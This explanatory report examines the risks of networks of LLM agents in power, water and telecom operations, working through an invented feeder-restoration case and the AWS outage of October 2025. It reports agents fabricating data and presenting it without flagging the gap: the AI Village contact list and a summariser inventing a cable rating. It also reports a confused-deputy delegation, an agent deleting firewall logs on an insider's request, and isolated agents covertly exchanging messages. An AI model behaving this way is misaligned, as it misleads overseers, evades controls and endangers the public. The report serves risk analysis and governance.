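# Governing Networks of AI Agents in Critical Infrastructure: Cascading Errors and Shared Blind Spots

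## What changes when one AI agent becomes several

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word, which is enough for it to answer questions, summarise documents and write software. An LLM agent is such a model running inside software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Operators of electricity, water and telecommunications networks have begun to try out LLM agents, and in some designs several agents pass work to one another. Governing such a system means deciding what the agents may do, choosing their settings, testing them together, monitoring them in use and taking responsibility for the outcome. Each of these tasks is harder with several agents than with one, mainly because of what the agents pass to one another.

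### The agent and its loop

When an agent is asked to find out why a pump has stopped, its language model receives the instruction as text. The model writes a plan and a machine-readable request for the pump's latest readings. The surrounding software runs the query and adds the readings to the model's next input. The model then writes another step based on those readings, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a conclusion or the software stops it at a limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop of planning, acting and observing as the mark of an agent. It uses the term "workflow" for a program that calls a language model several times in a fixed order, with no loop.

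The loop lets an agent try something else when a first attempt fails, but it also makes the agent harder to predict than ordinary software. The same group, at Australia's Gradient Institute, described this problem a year earlier in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). In their account, an agent may do expert work on a hard task and fail at a related, easier one. A small change of wording can alter its output, and identical inputs can lead to different actions because the model picks its words partly at random.

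Some of these failures are hallucinations, which are fabrications presented in the same form and as fluently as facts. They occur partly because the model produces text that is likely to come next, and where a record is blank, a plausible number is likely text. In a conversation, a person reads the fabrication before anything happens, but an agent can act on it in its next step or pass it to another agent.

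### Infrastructure, and the equipment that runs it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The United States counts sixteen such sectors, including energy, water, communications, transport, dams, healthcare and food, according to the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute. These sectors depend on one another, and NIST describes how a failure could spread between them. A microwave link fails, and a power company can no longer see or control part of its transmission network. A large generator goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that reaches water treatment and pipelines. Engineers knew about this kind of cascade long before LLMs existed. AI agents can create another kind when they pass on a mistaken statement and build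 on it, and this could set off a physical cascade.

Operational technology, or OT, consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and switches. An error in OT can open a breaker or let untreated water through a valve, which no correction to the record can undo, whereas an error in office computing usually damages information first, such as an invoice that somebody can correct. For this reason *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners from several countries, reserves the word "safety" for physical harm to people or property. According to NIST, control loops complete a cycle in anything from milliseconds to minutes, so automatic controllers often have to act where people would be too slow. NIST still considers human oversight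 essential in most safety-critical operations.

LLMs are mostly used away from this equipment. CISA and its partners use the Purdue model, a standard scheme that sorts an operator's systems into levels, from field devices at level 0 up to business networks at levels 4 and 5. Older predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the operational technology (OT) network. An LLM agent at levels 4 and 5 cannot open a switch itself, but a person may open one because of what the agent wrote.

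It is hard to tell how far operators have gone beyond this. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their 2026 report and found that systems of deliberately connected agents were still rare outside software development. The kinds of company they name include online marketplaces and insurers but not utilities. They do mention a trial at Telstra, the Australian telecommunications company, in which agents detect an outage and shift network applications to healthy hardware. Published work on power grids is experimental. *Grid-Agent* (2025) describes a system in which several LLM agents look for electrical violations and propose remedies, and presents it as an exploration, not a product ready for use.

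### One organisation in control

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues consider only what they call a governed environment, in which one organisation controls the configuration and deployment of every agent. They also assume that the agents communicate over common infrastructure, that all of them are bound by the same rules on access and resources, and that only authenticated participants can join.

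This leaves out agents that belong to business partners or competitors, open markets where agents meet strangers, and hostile agents. The 2025 report also says little about how people and agents work together. It concentrates on unreliable models rather than deceptive ones, on the grounds that most of the risk to organisations then came from models that were not capable enough. That judgement was about the models of mid-2025, and operators should not assume it holds for later ones.

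The 2026 report renames the governed case "singular governance" and defines its limits more precisely. A water company that rents its model from a vendor is still covered, because the company and vendor are jointly deploying one agent. If the company's enquiry service starts answering messages from customers' own AI assistants, the company is no longer covered, perhaps without noticing, because agents it does not control now affect what its agents do.

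Controlling every agent is useful because the operator can change any setting, read any log and shut down any agent. But this control does not guarantee that the operator can predict what the agents will do once they are connected. The argument of the Gradient Institute reports starts from this point.

### Safe agents, unsafe collection

Reid and colleagues argue that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". One reason is that errors can spread, because an agent tends to accept another agent's false statement as a premise where a human colleague might question it. The 2026 report describes a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 four agents, including OpenAI's o3 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, were organising an event. The o3 agent made up a contact list of 93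 people and asked a Claude agent to look it up. The Claude agent found no list and created an empty file with the list's name in the shared storage. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real and spent four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

This is a single low-stakes case, and newer models have since replaced the ones involved. It is of interest because the error spread through a file, which made the invention look solid without any agent having to message another about it. Reid and colleagues accordingly use "link" for any channel by which one agent affects another, including shared files and databases, and they call a system multi-agent if two agents can affect what each other knows or does.

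Agents can also share weaknesses. Suppose an operator tests two fault-detecting agents separately, and each misses a few faults. If they miss different faults, each can catch what the other misses, but if they miss the same ones, the second agent adds only false reassurance. Their scores may be the same in either case, so the operator can't tell from separate scores alone whether the agents share a blind spot. This is a particular concern when the agents run on the same model.

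Other failures arise only from the interaction between agents. Reid and colleagues imagine a city recovering from a blackout, where an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", an engineering term meaning that it is no longer about to fail, though it is still too fragile for a full load. A second agent, which writes public announcements, interprets "stable" as "fixed" and tells residents that power is back. They all switch on their appliances, and the substation goes down again. Each agent might pass a test on its own material, because the failure comes from the different meanings they give to the same word.

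The substation example is hypothetical, so it shows how such a failure could happen but not how often. A mathematical argument supports the general claim. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, describe an agent as a rule that repeatedly asks a computer to run programs, and call it unsafe if it ever requests a program from some dangerous class. They report that, in this model, agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. They also prove that no algorithm can decide for every agent whether it is safe. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable in principle but intractable in general. If they are right, an operator cannot deduce that a group is safe from the safety of its members. However, the result does not show how often safe agents become unsafe together, and an ordinary mistake about a cable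 would hardly count as a dangerous program in their sense.

Measurements are scarcer, and their results are mixed. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on hazardous requests, first alone and then in pairs where one agent delegated to the other. Four models carried out more of the requests in pairs, and two carried out fewer. Policy has moved ahead of this evidence. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which supported the Gradient Institute's work, has stated that tests of single agents do not capture these risks and that the consequences for critical infrastructure could be serious. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) similarly argues that the compliance of each component does not guarantee control of the network. That seems right, and it is a reason to test the assembled system, but it does not show that assembled systems are usually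 worse.

### When several agents correct one another

A good objection to all this is that adding agents can reduce errors. People have someone else check their work to catch mistakes, and engineers do the same with software. In machine learning, an ensemble, a set of models that vote or average their outputs, is often more accurate than its individual members. Reid and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that several agents voting on a decision can correct the errors of one.

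Voting works only if the agents answer the same question, each is right more often than wrong, and none sees the others' answers before giving its own. Most importantly, their mistakes must fall largely on different inputs, so that the majority will outvote an agent that has gone wrong. If the agents share a weakness, most of them will make the same mistake, and the operator will see them agree.

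Agents in a chain each do a different job and pass on the result, so they don't vote on a shared answer. However capable a later agent is, it can catch an earlier mistake, such as a false summary, only if it has information from outside the chain to check against.

One experiment on power restoration helps to separate these effects. In *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, Chowdhury and Li (2026) had a team of LLM agents restore supply after a fault. The agents had separate roles, including proposing plans, choosing between them and explaining the choice. They could choose only from a list of actions that conventional software had found available. A power-flow calculation, which works out voltages and currents from the physics of the network, tested every plan in simulation before it was carried out. On simulated networks, the team restored more priority-weighted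 load than a single LLM agent with the same list and calculation.

So several agents can do better than one. But the comparison covers 25 test scenarios per network, all in simulation, and every agent in the team ran on the same model. The design also does not show agents catching each other's errors. The gain came from dividing up the planning. The power-flow calculation, which is not an LLM and computes voltages itself, rejected infeasible plans from both the team and the single agent.

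### An invented case: restoring supply after a fault

The following case and all its figures are invented. An electricity distributor supplies towns over feeders, the medium-voltage lines running from a substation. When a fault takes out part of a feeder, staff isolate the damaged section and try to supply the remaining customers from a neighbouring feeder by closing a normally open connection called a tie switch. This works only if the neighbouring feeder can carry the extra load. The distributor has introduced five LLM agents to prepare this work.

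| Agent | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Weather, meter history | Expected demand on each feeder over the next hours |
| Network-state summariser | The forecast, switch positions, equipment records, crew reports | One summary of what is live, what is out and how much each feeder can carry |
| Switching planner | The summary | An ordered list of switches to open and close |
| Plan checker | The plan and the summary | A pass, or a return with reasons |
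| Notice writer | The checked plan | Messages to customers with expected restoration times |

The first four agents work in a chain with a fixed order of handoffs, but each runs its own loop and can query its sources more than once. The distributor configures all five agents, and no outside agent can write to anything they read, so the environment is governed. No agent can operate a switch. A human operator in the control room reads the plan and the checker's verdict, approves or rejects the plan, and carries out the switching. Customer notices go out after approval. Protection relays measure the current on each feeder and open a breaker when it stays above a set value. NIST notes that such relays can act on local programming without instructions from the control centre. In this system, they take no input from the agents.

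One evening a fault cuts off part of a feeder. The equipment record for a cable on the neighbouring feeder is missing the cable's rating, which is 300 amperes. The summariser writes 400, a normal figure for cables on that network, and does not mention the gap. The planner finds that closing the tie switch would bring the load on the cable to 380 amperes, within the stated limit, and plans to move all the disconnected customers across. The checker compares 380 with the 400 in the summary and passes the plan. The operator sees a complete plan that has passed its check, and approves it. The notice writer tells customers that their power is back. Shortly afterwards the relay on the neighbouring feeder, set at 350 amperes, opens the breaker, and customers the fault had not affected lose their supply as well.

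The planner and the checker both calculated correctly. The checker had been added to catch bad plans and would have caught one that exceeded 400 amperes, but it took its figure for the cable from the same summary the planner used. The operator saw what looked like a proposal and an independent confirmation, though both relied on the same invented number.

The relay limited the damage because it measured the current directly, but it would not have stopped a smaller overload. A current of 330 amperes would have been above the cable's rating but below the relay's setting, so the breaker would have stayed closed while the cable heated up.

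## Deciding what the agents may be allowed to do

The distributor in the invented case gave five jobs to five LLM agents. Before that, it had to decide whether each job needed an agent and, if so, how much the agent could do without asking a person. This order makes sense because if a simple program can do the job, there is no agent whose authority needs to be decided.

### Whether a task needs an agent

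An operator has four broad options. A fixed program applies rules that engineers wrote in advance and always gives the same answer to the same input. A workflow runs a fixed sequence of model calls, which suits jobs such as finding the cable number in a crew's written report. A single agent chooses its own next step, which helps when nobody can list the steps beforehand. Several agents divide the work, and each may see only part of the information. Each option is harder to test than the one before it, so an operator should have a reason for moving to the next.

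CISA and its partners tell operators to check whether an established capability meets the need before they turn to AI, and to account for the cost of maintaining the new system and defending the extra equipment. Their fictional example is a company whose generators fail too often. Before recommending any technology, the company sets targets of 30 days' warning of a failure, a quarter less downtime, 15 per cent lower maintenance costs and few false alarms. If a conventional product met those targets, the company would not need AI.

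The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, adds the option of dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. Reid and colleagues make a similar point in the first of their controls against cascading errors, which is to use a workflow rather than an agent if a workflow will do.

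If the invented distributor followed this advice, it would remove most of its agents. Statistical models can forecast demand. Switch positions and cable ratings sit in databases, and a plain query for the missing rating would have returned a blank where the summariser wrote 400. A power-flow calculation that took its ratings from the equipment records could do the checker's work, and it could stop when it found no rating. The remaining work is mostly reading crews' free-text reports and writing readable notices for customers, which a workflow with one model call for each could handle. The planner is the strongest case for using an agent, because a storm can produce combinations of faults and half-finished repairs that nobody wrote rules for.

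### One agent against several

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure when a team of agents does better than one. They ran each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and instructions and a matched computing budget. In the "independent" team, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the "centralised" team, an agent called the orchestrator divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Agents in the "decentralised" team debated with one another, and the "hybrid" team had both an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The revised version of the paper covers 260 combinations of model, arrangement and test.

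| Test | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Searching the web | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Command-line computing tasks | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Repairing software | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
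| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

The average change across all teams and tests was −0.3 per cent, but some gains and losses were large. Kim and colleagues looked at records of individual runs to see why the results varied. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft task was to make objects from materials, and each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages about these tasks.

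The study's design probably makes teams look somewhat worse than they would be in practice. The 70 per cent loss was the independent team's result, and few engineers would choose that kind of team for step-by-step planning. Giving teams the same computing budget as the single agent also puts them at a disadvantage, because every message leaves less for the task. A utility whose customers have lost supply might be willing to pay for more computing, but that would not remove the extra exchanges. Centralised teams took about 28 turns on average, compared with 7 for the single agent, and only some of those turns can run at the same time.

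The researchers also propose that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 per cent of a task, adding agents tends to lower the score. They derive this threshold from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In standardised units, the effect of adding agents is 0.040 minus 0.236 times the single agent's score. The effect turns negative when that score passes 0.17, which converts to roughly 45 per cent.

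The general idea is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the figure is uncertain. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and Kim and colleagues downgraded the 0.236 to a "directional pattern" after accounting for having only six tests. Their results also include exceptions. On office tasks, the decentralised team gained a little even though the single agent was well above the threshold, and on command-line tasks the centralised team did worse even though the single agent was below it. They do report that the threshold correctly predicted the outcome for 94 per cent of 16 pairings of model and test, though each of those runs used only 20 tasks. An operator would do better to build the single agent first and measure it on their own task than to rely on the 45 per cent.

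If a team still looks worthwhile, the evidence favours a small one. Kim and colleagues estimate that, with a fixed budget, having more than three or four agents leaves each with too little to reason with, although in a side experiment with up to nine agents, one of the weaker models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports an optimum of about eight agents for developing applications, but this is the number at which each agent uses the fewest tokens, the fragments of text by which model use is metered. Total token use kept rising beyond that number, and the result does not show whether eight agents make fewer mistakes than one.

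Kim and colleagues did not test fixed programs or workflows, so their study cannot show whether an operator needs agents at all. They also tested nothing from power, water or telecommunications. In Chowdhury and Li's simulations of restoring supply, a team of agents did better than a single agent. The Minecraft results would suggest the opposite, because restoration resembles that task in one way, in that each switch changes the load the rest of the network must carry. The team may have done better because conventional software kept track of the physical constraints, so the agents did not have to. If so, that software may matter more than the number of agents.

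Security is another argument for using several agents, separate from accuracy. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries between them, so that an attacker who takes over one agent does not gain the permissions of the others. For example, an agent that writes customer notices handles customers' details but does not need to see the network's switch positions. This is a good reason to separate permissions but a weaker reason to have more agents, because an operator can also give different permissions to different steps of a workflow.

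### How much authority to grant

If the distributor keeps all five agents, at least for a trial, it can choose among four levels of authority for each. A read-only agent looks up information and reports it, and an advisory agent also recommends what to do. At the third level, the agent prepares an action, and software carries it out once a person has approved it. At the fourth, the agent acts without approval, within hard limits that software outside the model enforces.

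The right level depends partly on what could happen physically, how much time a person would have to step in, and whether people can undo the effect. Undoing the command may not undo the effect. An operator can reopen a tie switch in moments, but that does not repair a cable that has overheated or help a worker who was touching a line when it became live.

Time is the most awkward of these considerations, because having less of it strengthens the case for letting a machine act alone but makes it less likely that anyone will correct the machine. In electricity networks, though, conventional devices such as protection relays already make the fastest decisions, and CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may not meet the timing requirements of operational technology. An LLM agent that needs many turns to reach an answer is a poor substitute for a relay. If such agents ever act alone, it will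 more likely be in work that takes minutes, where people can reverse a mistake and no conventional automation exists.

The two official documents approach the agents' authority differently. CISA and its partners focus on physical equipment in their December 2025 guidance, and write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to ensure that any process using AI can fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. They also prefer designs in which the OT network sends data out to the AI system, so that the AI system has no standing access to the network.

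The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is about agents in ordinary IT. They advise organisations to classify each action by its impact, likelihood and reversibility, to require human approval before any high-impact action, and to widen an agent's autonomy in stages, with a way to reverse this if it fails. The organisation, not the agent, must decide where approval is necessary, and the agent should be unable to change its own privileges. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an update agent broad write access so that it can install patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Withholding access to the logs would have been stronger protection than instructing the agent to stick to patching.

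Both documents apply to the invented distributor, whose agents run on office systems but make mistakes that affect the cables. Neither document is binding in itself, and legal duties are separate. The May guidance is also somewhat inconsistent. In the introduction, the agencies say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They later recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if organisations followed that rule. In the conclusion, they make the weaker recommendation that organisations begin with low-risk tasks.

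On the stricter reading, even an agent that only reads and summarises equipment records falls outside what the agencies recommend, because the December guidance lists network diagrams and asset inventories among the data most valuable to attackers. Using one in a contained trial seems defensible, but the distributor should record that it has departed from the advice and why.

In the May guidance, the agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they reserve human approval for high stakes. Relying on several agents looks unsafe for this kind of system. In the invented case, a third agent reading the same summary would probably have approved the plan too.

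For the invented distributor, the levels might come out as follows.

| Agent | Authority | Can people undo the effect of an error? | Time to intervene | Worst physical consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | Read only | Yes, until someone switches on the strength of it | Hours, while meters show the true load | Overload later in the evening |
| Network-state summariser | Read only | Yes, until someone switches on the strength of it | Minutes, before the operator approves the plan | Overload, or a live line where a crew is working |
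| Switching planner | Advise | They can reverse the switching, but not damage or injury | Minutes before approval, perhaps seconds after | The same |
| Plan checker | Advise, with power to hold a plan | They can release a plan held by mistake; a wrong pass is as serious as a wrong plan | Minutes, before the operator approves the plan | The same |
| Notice writer | Act after approval | They can correct a notice, but some customers will already have relied on it | Minutes, before the notice goes out | A customer who needs powered medical equipment stays in a home without supply |

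An agent with read-only access can still cause harm. The summariser changed no records and operated no equipment, but its invented figure led to an overload. Read-only access prevents it from writing 400 into the equipment record, where the figure would mislead everyone who looked it up later, but doesn't prevent the next agent in the chain from acting on the figure. The distributor therefore has to judge the summariser by what others will do with its output.

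The checker can be allowed to hold a plan, but it should not be able to authorise one, because a bad plan that it passes may damage equipment. If it holds a good plan, customers wait longer, but the operator can override the hold. The operator should see the cable's original record next to the checker's verdict, in case the checker has passed a bad plan.

The planner should stay at the advisory level. Planning a restoration takes at least several minutes, so a person has time to look at the plan, and switching by hand lets the operator stop between steps. Letting software run the whole approved sequence would save some time but remove those pauses.

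In this case, the operator approves the switching plan and the notices follow automatically, so nobody approves the notices. The notice writer therefore works at the fourth level, though nobody intended it. The distributor could add a separate approval, or it could accept the fourth level and set proper limits: fixed wording, restoration times taken only from the approved plan, and no message that power is back until customers' meters show it. On the storm-free evening in the case, those limits would have delayed the false notice only as long as the supply lasted, so the distributor would also need a rule for correcting a notice when the supply fails again.

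### The case for going further

Caution also has drawbacks. While the power is off, water pumps may stop and people who depend on medical equipment at home may be in danger. During a storm, a control room can have more faults than its engineers can handle. CISA and its partners list efficiency, better decisions and lower costs as possible benefits of AI. How much an operator gains depends on which tasks take up the time now.

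Suppose, again with invented figures, that a storm causes 24 faults and the distributor has two engineers, who each need half an hour to plan the switching for one fault. The last plan is ready after six hours. If the agents draft the plans and an engineer can check each draft in ten minutes, the last one is ready after about two hours. This saves about four hours without letting an agent operate anything. Removing the check would save at most two more hours, and no engineer would be looking for errors like the missing cable rating in any of the 24 plans.

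The result depends on whether engineers can properly check a plan in ten minutes. If they must rebuild the plan before they can trust it, most of the gain disappears. If they get into the habit of approving plans after a glance, the agents are in effect acting alone, although nobody decided that they should.

A shortage of engineers makes drafts more valuable, but CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A distributor that used the agents to run its control room with fewer engineers would have fewer people able to take over in the next storm, when a failure would do the most harm. It would be safer to use the time saved for checking and practice before cutting any posts.

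There is a good case for letting agents draft and summarise under supervision, but a much weaker one for letting them switch live equipment. The case for switching could become stronger if agents prove reliable on an operator's own network, and the staged approach in the May guidance allows for that. It would also be stronger where waiting for approval does more harm than a wrong but reversible action.

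### What operators are running

Telstra's trial of a self-healing network is the closest example of that last situation that Reid and colleagues describe. The agents move network applications without asking for approval, but engineers can usually move them back. Moving applications also doesn't open a valve or make a power line live, so it is a better candidate for autonomy than switching a feeder. However, this is still a trial, and Reid and colleagues mention it only briefly and give no error rate.

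The other systems they list are mostly commercial products for office and computing work. They include Microsoft's Azure SRE agent, which responds to incidents across an organisation's computing systems, and an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments. Companies can buy such systems, but neither example is evidence of how agents would handle pumps or substations. In electricity, *Grid-Agent* and Chowdhury and Li's restoration team are research prototypes.

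Official descriptions can give a different impression. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners open the May guidance by stating that agentic AI systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". Their examples are scenarios about procurement, customer support and software updates. The statement is compatible with the mid-2026 finding of Reid and colleagues that deliberately connected agents were still rare, because an infrastructure company can use many single agents in its offices without linking them. But the kinds of company Reid and colleagues describe don't include utilities, so their finding is weak evidence about what utilities do.

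The uses they found were mostly cautious. Companies used agents internally where a person could review the output or a program could verify it, as with computer code. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs and strict limits. Some of these systems had several stages, such as a router that passed a customer's query to a specialist, but often only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole original query. This leaves less room for misunderstanding than the invented distributor's chain, where the planner works from a summary.

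Links can also form without anyone planning them. According to Reid and colleagues, office assistants working for different employees may become connected through shared documents and calendars. Suppliers are adding agents to everyday office software. CISA and its partners report that some OT devices now come with AI built in, so they advise operators to secure a contractual right to disable such features. If an engineer's office assistant at the invented distributor could edit the equipment records, it would be a sixth agent in the restoration system, even though the design doesn't include it.

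## Mapping how the agents depend on each other

A dependency map records everything that can affect what an agent knows or does. It should include connections nobody planned, such as those created by the engineer's office assistant. An operator needs the map to estimate how far an error could spread, because errors can travel only along these connections.

### Drawing the map

The operator begins by listing each agent's model and version, data sources and tools, along with what those tools let it change. The list should record what the agent is actually permitted to do, even if that exceeds its intended use. If an agent only needs to read a database but its account has write access, the list should say that it can write. The list should also state whether the agent keeps a memory between tasks, because a mistake stored in memory can affect later plans.

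A practical way to find the links between agents is to list everything each agent can change and identify which other agents read it. Messages are easy to map, but a diagram of them leaves out the effects agents have on each other through shared state. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems formally. In its notation, C(i, j, t) = 1 if agent i can send a message to agent j at time t, and 0 if it cannot. The agents' actions also change a shared state, and each agent observes part of that state. So even if C(i, j, t) is always 0, agent i can affect agent j by changing something that j later observes, such as a file or a database entry. For an electricity distributor, it may also be the network itself, because a plan that moves customers to another feeder changes the load that the meters record.

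Forbidding agents to communicate does not guarantee that they are isolated from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages. The operator should therefore compare the dependency map with logs of what the agents read and write.

The operator then marks which agents can give work to others. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe a failure known as the confused deputy, in which an agent without permission to do something asks an agent that has it, and the second agent carries out the request as though it were authorised. LLM agents are prone to this because developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. An agent's effective permissions therefore include those of every agent that accepts its requests. If an agent can start new agents, the map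 should show those too, because they may keep running after the operator shuts down the agent that started them.

With the links drawn, the operator can look for single points of failure, which are parts that several others depend on with no alternative, and feedback loops, where following the links leads back to the starting point. For each part, it helps to ask what would happen if its output were missing and, separately, what would happen if it were wrong. Missing output tends to stop the work, so somebody notices, but the work may continue with wrong output and nobody may notice the error.

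### The distributor's map

Suppose the distributor in this invented case rents one model from one supplier for all five agents. Its map might look like this:

| Part | Tools and permissions | Directly affects | Can give work to | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model | None by itself | All five agents | Nobody | All five agents may make related mistakes |
| Engineers' office assistants | Can edit equipment records | Equipment records | Nobody | An invented rating looks official |
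| Equipment records | None | Summariser | Nobody | The same false rating enters every plan that uses the cable |
| Load forecaster | Queries weather and meter history | Summariser | Nobody | A feeder seems to have more or less room than it has |
| Network-state summariser | Queries the forecast, switch positions, equipment records and crew reports | Planner, checker | Nobody | Planner and checker start from the same error |
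| Switching planner | Reads the summary, drafts plans | Checker, operator | Checker | The operator may approve unsafe switching |
| Plan checker | Reads the summary, can hold a plan | Planner, operator, notice writer | Planner, by returning a plan | A bad plan looks confirmed, or a good one waits |
| Notice writer | Sends messages after approval | Customers | Nobody | Customers rely on a false restoration time |
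| Control-room operator | Approves plans, operates switches | Network, notice writer | Planner, notice writer | Equipment or people may come to harm |
| Network and customers | None | Forecaster through meters, summariser through switch positions | Nobody | Faulty readings distort the next plan |

The summary is a single point of failure because both the planner and the checker depend on it. An obvious fix is to let the checker read the equipment records directly, which would have revealed that the rating was blank and the 400 amperes invented. This would not help if the records contained a wrong rating, because the planner would still get it through the summary and the checker would read it directly. The protection relay is not in the table because it takes no input from the agents.

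The planner and the checker form a short loop. The checker sends a plan back with its reasons, and the planner revises it. Unless someone sets a limit, they can keep exchanging drafts while customers wait.

Another loop runs through the physical network. During an outage, the meters of disconnected customers record no load. If the forecaster treats those readings as low demand, the summary will overstate the spare capacity on the feeder, and the planner may move too many customers onto it. If the relay then opens, more meters drop to zero and the next forecast is lower still. The map shows only that this loop is possible, so the distributor would have to test whether the forecaster makes this mistake.

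### Amazon's outage of October 2025

Interactions between automated components caused a well-documented failure in cloud computing. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, disrupted services in its Northern Virginia region for more than fourteen hours. The components were conventional programs, not LLM agents.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, the disruption began in the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other services rely on. A program called the Planner regularly wrote new plans for directing traffic to servers. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, carried out the plans from separate locations, so that if one failed, the others could continue.

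Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the last one applied. On the night of the outage, one Enactor made this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied the latest. The delayed Enactor then overwrote it with an old plan because its check was out of date. The second Enactor, which was starting to delete plans much older than its own, deleted the one the first had just applied. This left DynamoDB's regional address empty. None of the Enactors could repair it, so engineers had to.

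All three Enactors changed the same address records, and one could delete a plan that another was using, even though AWS describes them as operating fully independently. A map of the messages between them would not have shown this dependency.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then the failure had spread. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one, which is a time-limited claim that it must keep renewing. It needed DynamoDB to renew them. When DynamoDB came back, there were so many leases to re-establish that they expired before the software could finish, and each failure added more work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines to clear the queues. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the failure also crippled the messaging service Signal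 for hours.

AWS had also designed its customer support site to bypass a source of account data if that source failed to respond. During the outage the source returned invalid data, which the bypass was not designed to handle, and the site locked out legitimate users.

The timing problem could also occur in the distributor's system. If a crew changes a switch after the checker has passed a plan, the operator will see a pass that was valid for the network before the change. One company's account of conventional software cannot show how often LLM agents would fail this way.

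### Three arrangements and six failure modes

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe three common arrangements of agents and how each tends to fail. The first is an orchestrator with specialised delegates, as when a research system assigns literature search to one agent and coding to another. The delegates usually don't see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all of their work suffers.

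A collaborating group, which the report calls a swarm, has no central control. Its members discuss a shared problem, such as the cause of a major breakdown, and contribute different kinds of expertise. Separate agents with standing tasks each serve their own department for a long period and contact the others only when they need to. An agent of this kind may not know at the start which other agents exist.

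The report's classification has six failure modes.

| Failure mode | Name in the 2025 report | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading errors: later agents build on an earlier mistake | Cascading reliability failures | Every arrangement; an orchestrator's mistake can reach all its delegates |
| Communication failure: a message loses or changes its meaning | Inter-agent communication failures | Groups and separate agents, where nobody sees the whole task |
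| Correlated errors: similar agents fail on the same inputs | Monoculture collapse | Groups that rely on their members' differences |
| Conformity: agents move towards an answer because others gave it | Conformity bias | Groups with continuing discussion |
| Wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do | Deficient theory of mind | Groups and separate agents |
| Conflicting objectives | Mixed motive dynamics | Separate agents, each with its own target |

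These pairings are judgements based on how information and goals are distributed, and Reid and colleagues caution that all six failure modes are relevant everywhere. A real system may combine arrangements. The distributor's five agents work in a fixed chain, with software rather than an orchestrator deciding the order, while the engineers' office assistants are separate agents with standing tasks. The distributor therefore has to consider more than the failures paired with a chain.

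### When a message changes its meaning

Agents can miscommunicate even when every statement they make is true. In Reid and colleagues' invented blackout, the grid agent correctly called the substation "stable", and the trouble began when the public-notice agent took the word to mean "fixed". A message stating how much load the substation could safely carry would have left less room for error.

Ordinary control-room language is often ambiguous too. A crew that reports a line "clear" may mean that no branches are on it or that no one is working near it. A person who was unsure would probably ask. Reid and colleagues warn that an LLM agent may instead invent the missing detail, and may also ignore a message, forget it in a long exchange or treat a prohibition as an instruction. Natural language also conveys certainty poorly. "Probably 400 amperes" can become "400 amperes" after one agent passes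 it to another.

The 2026 report also describes a slower process, in which agents that work together for a long time gradually change how they use a term, so there may be no single wrong message to find.

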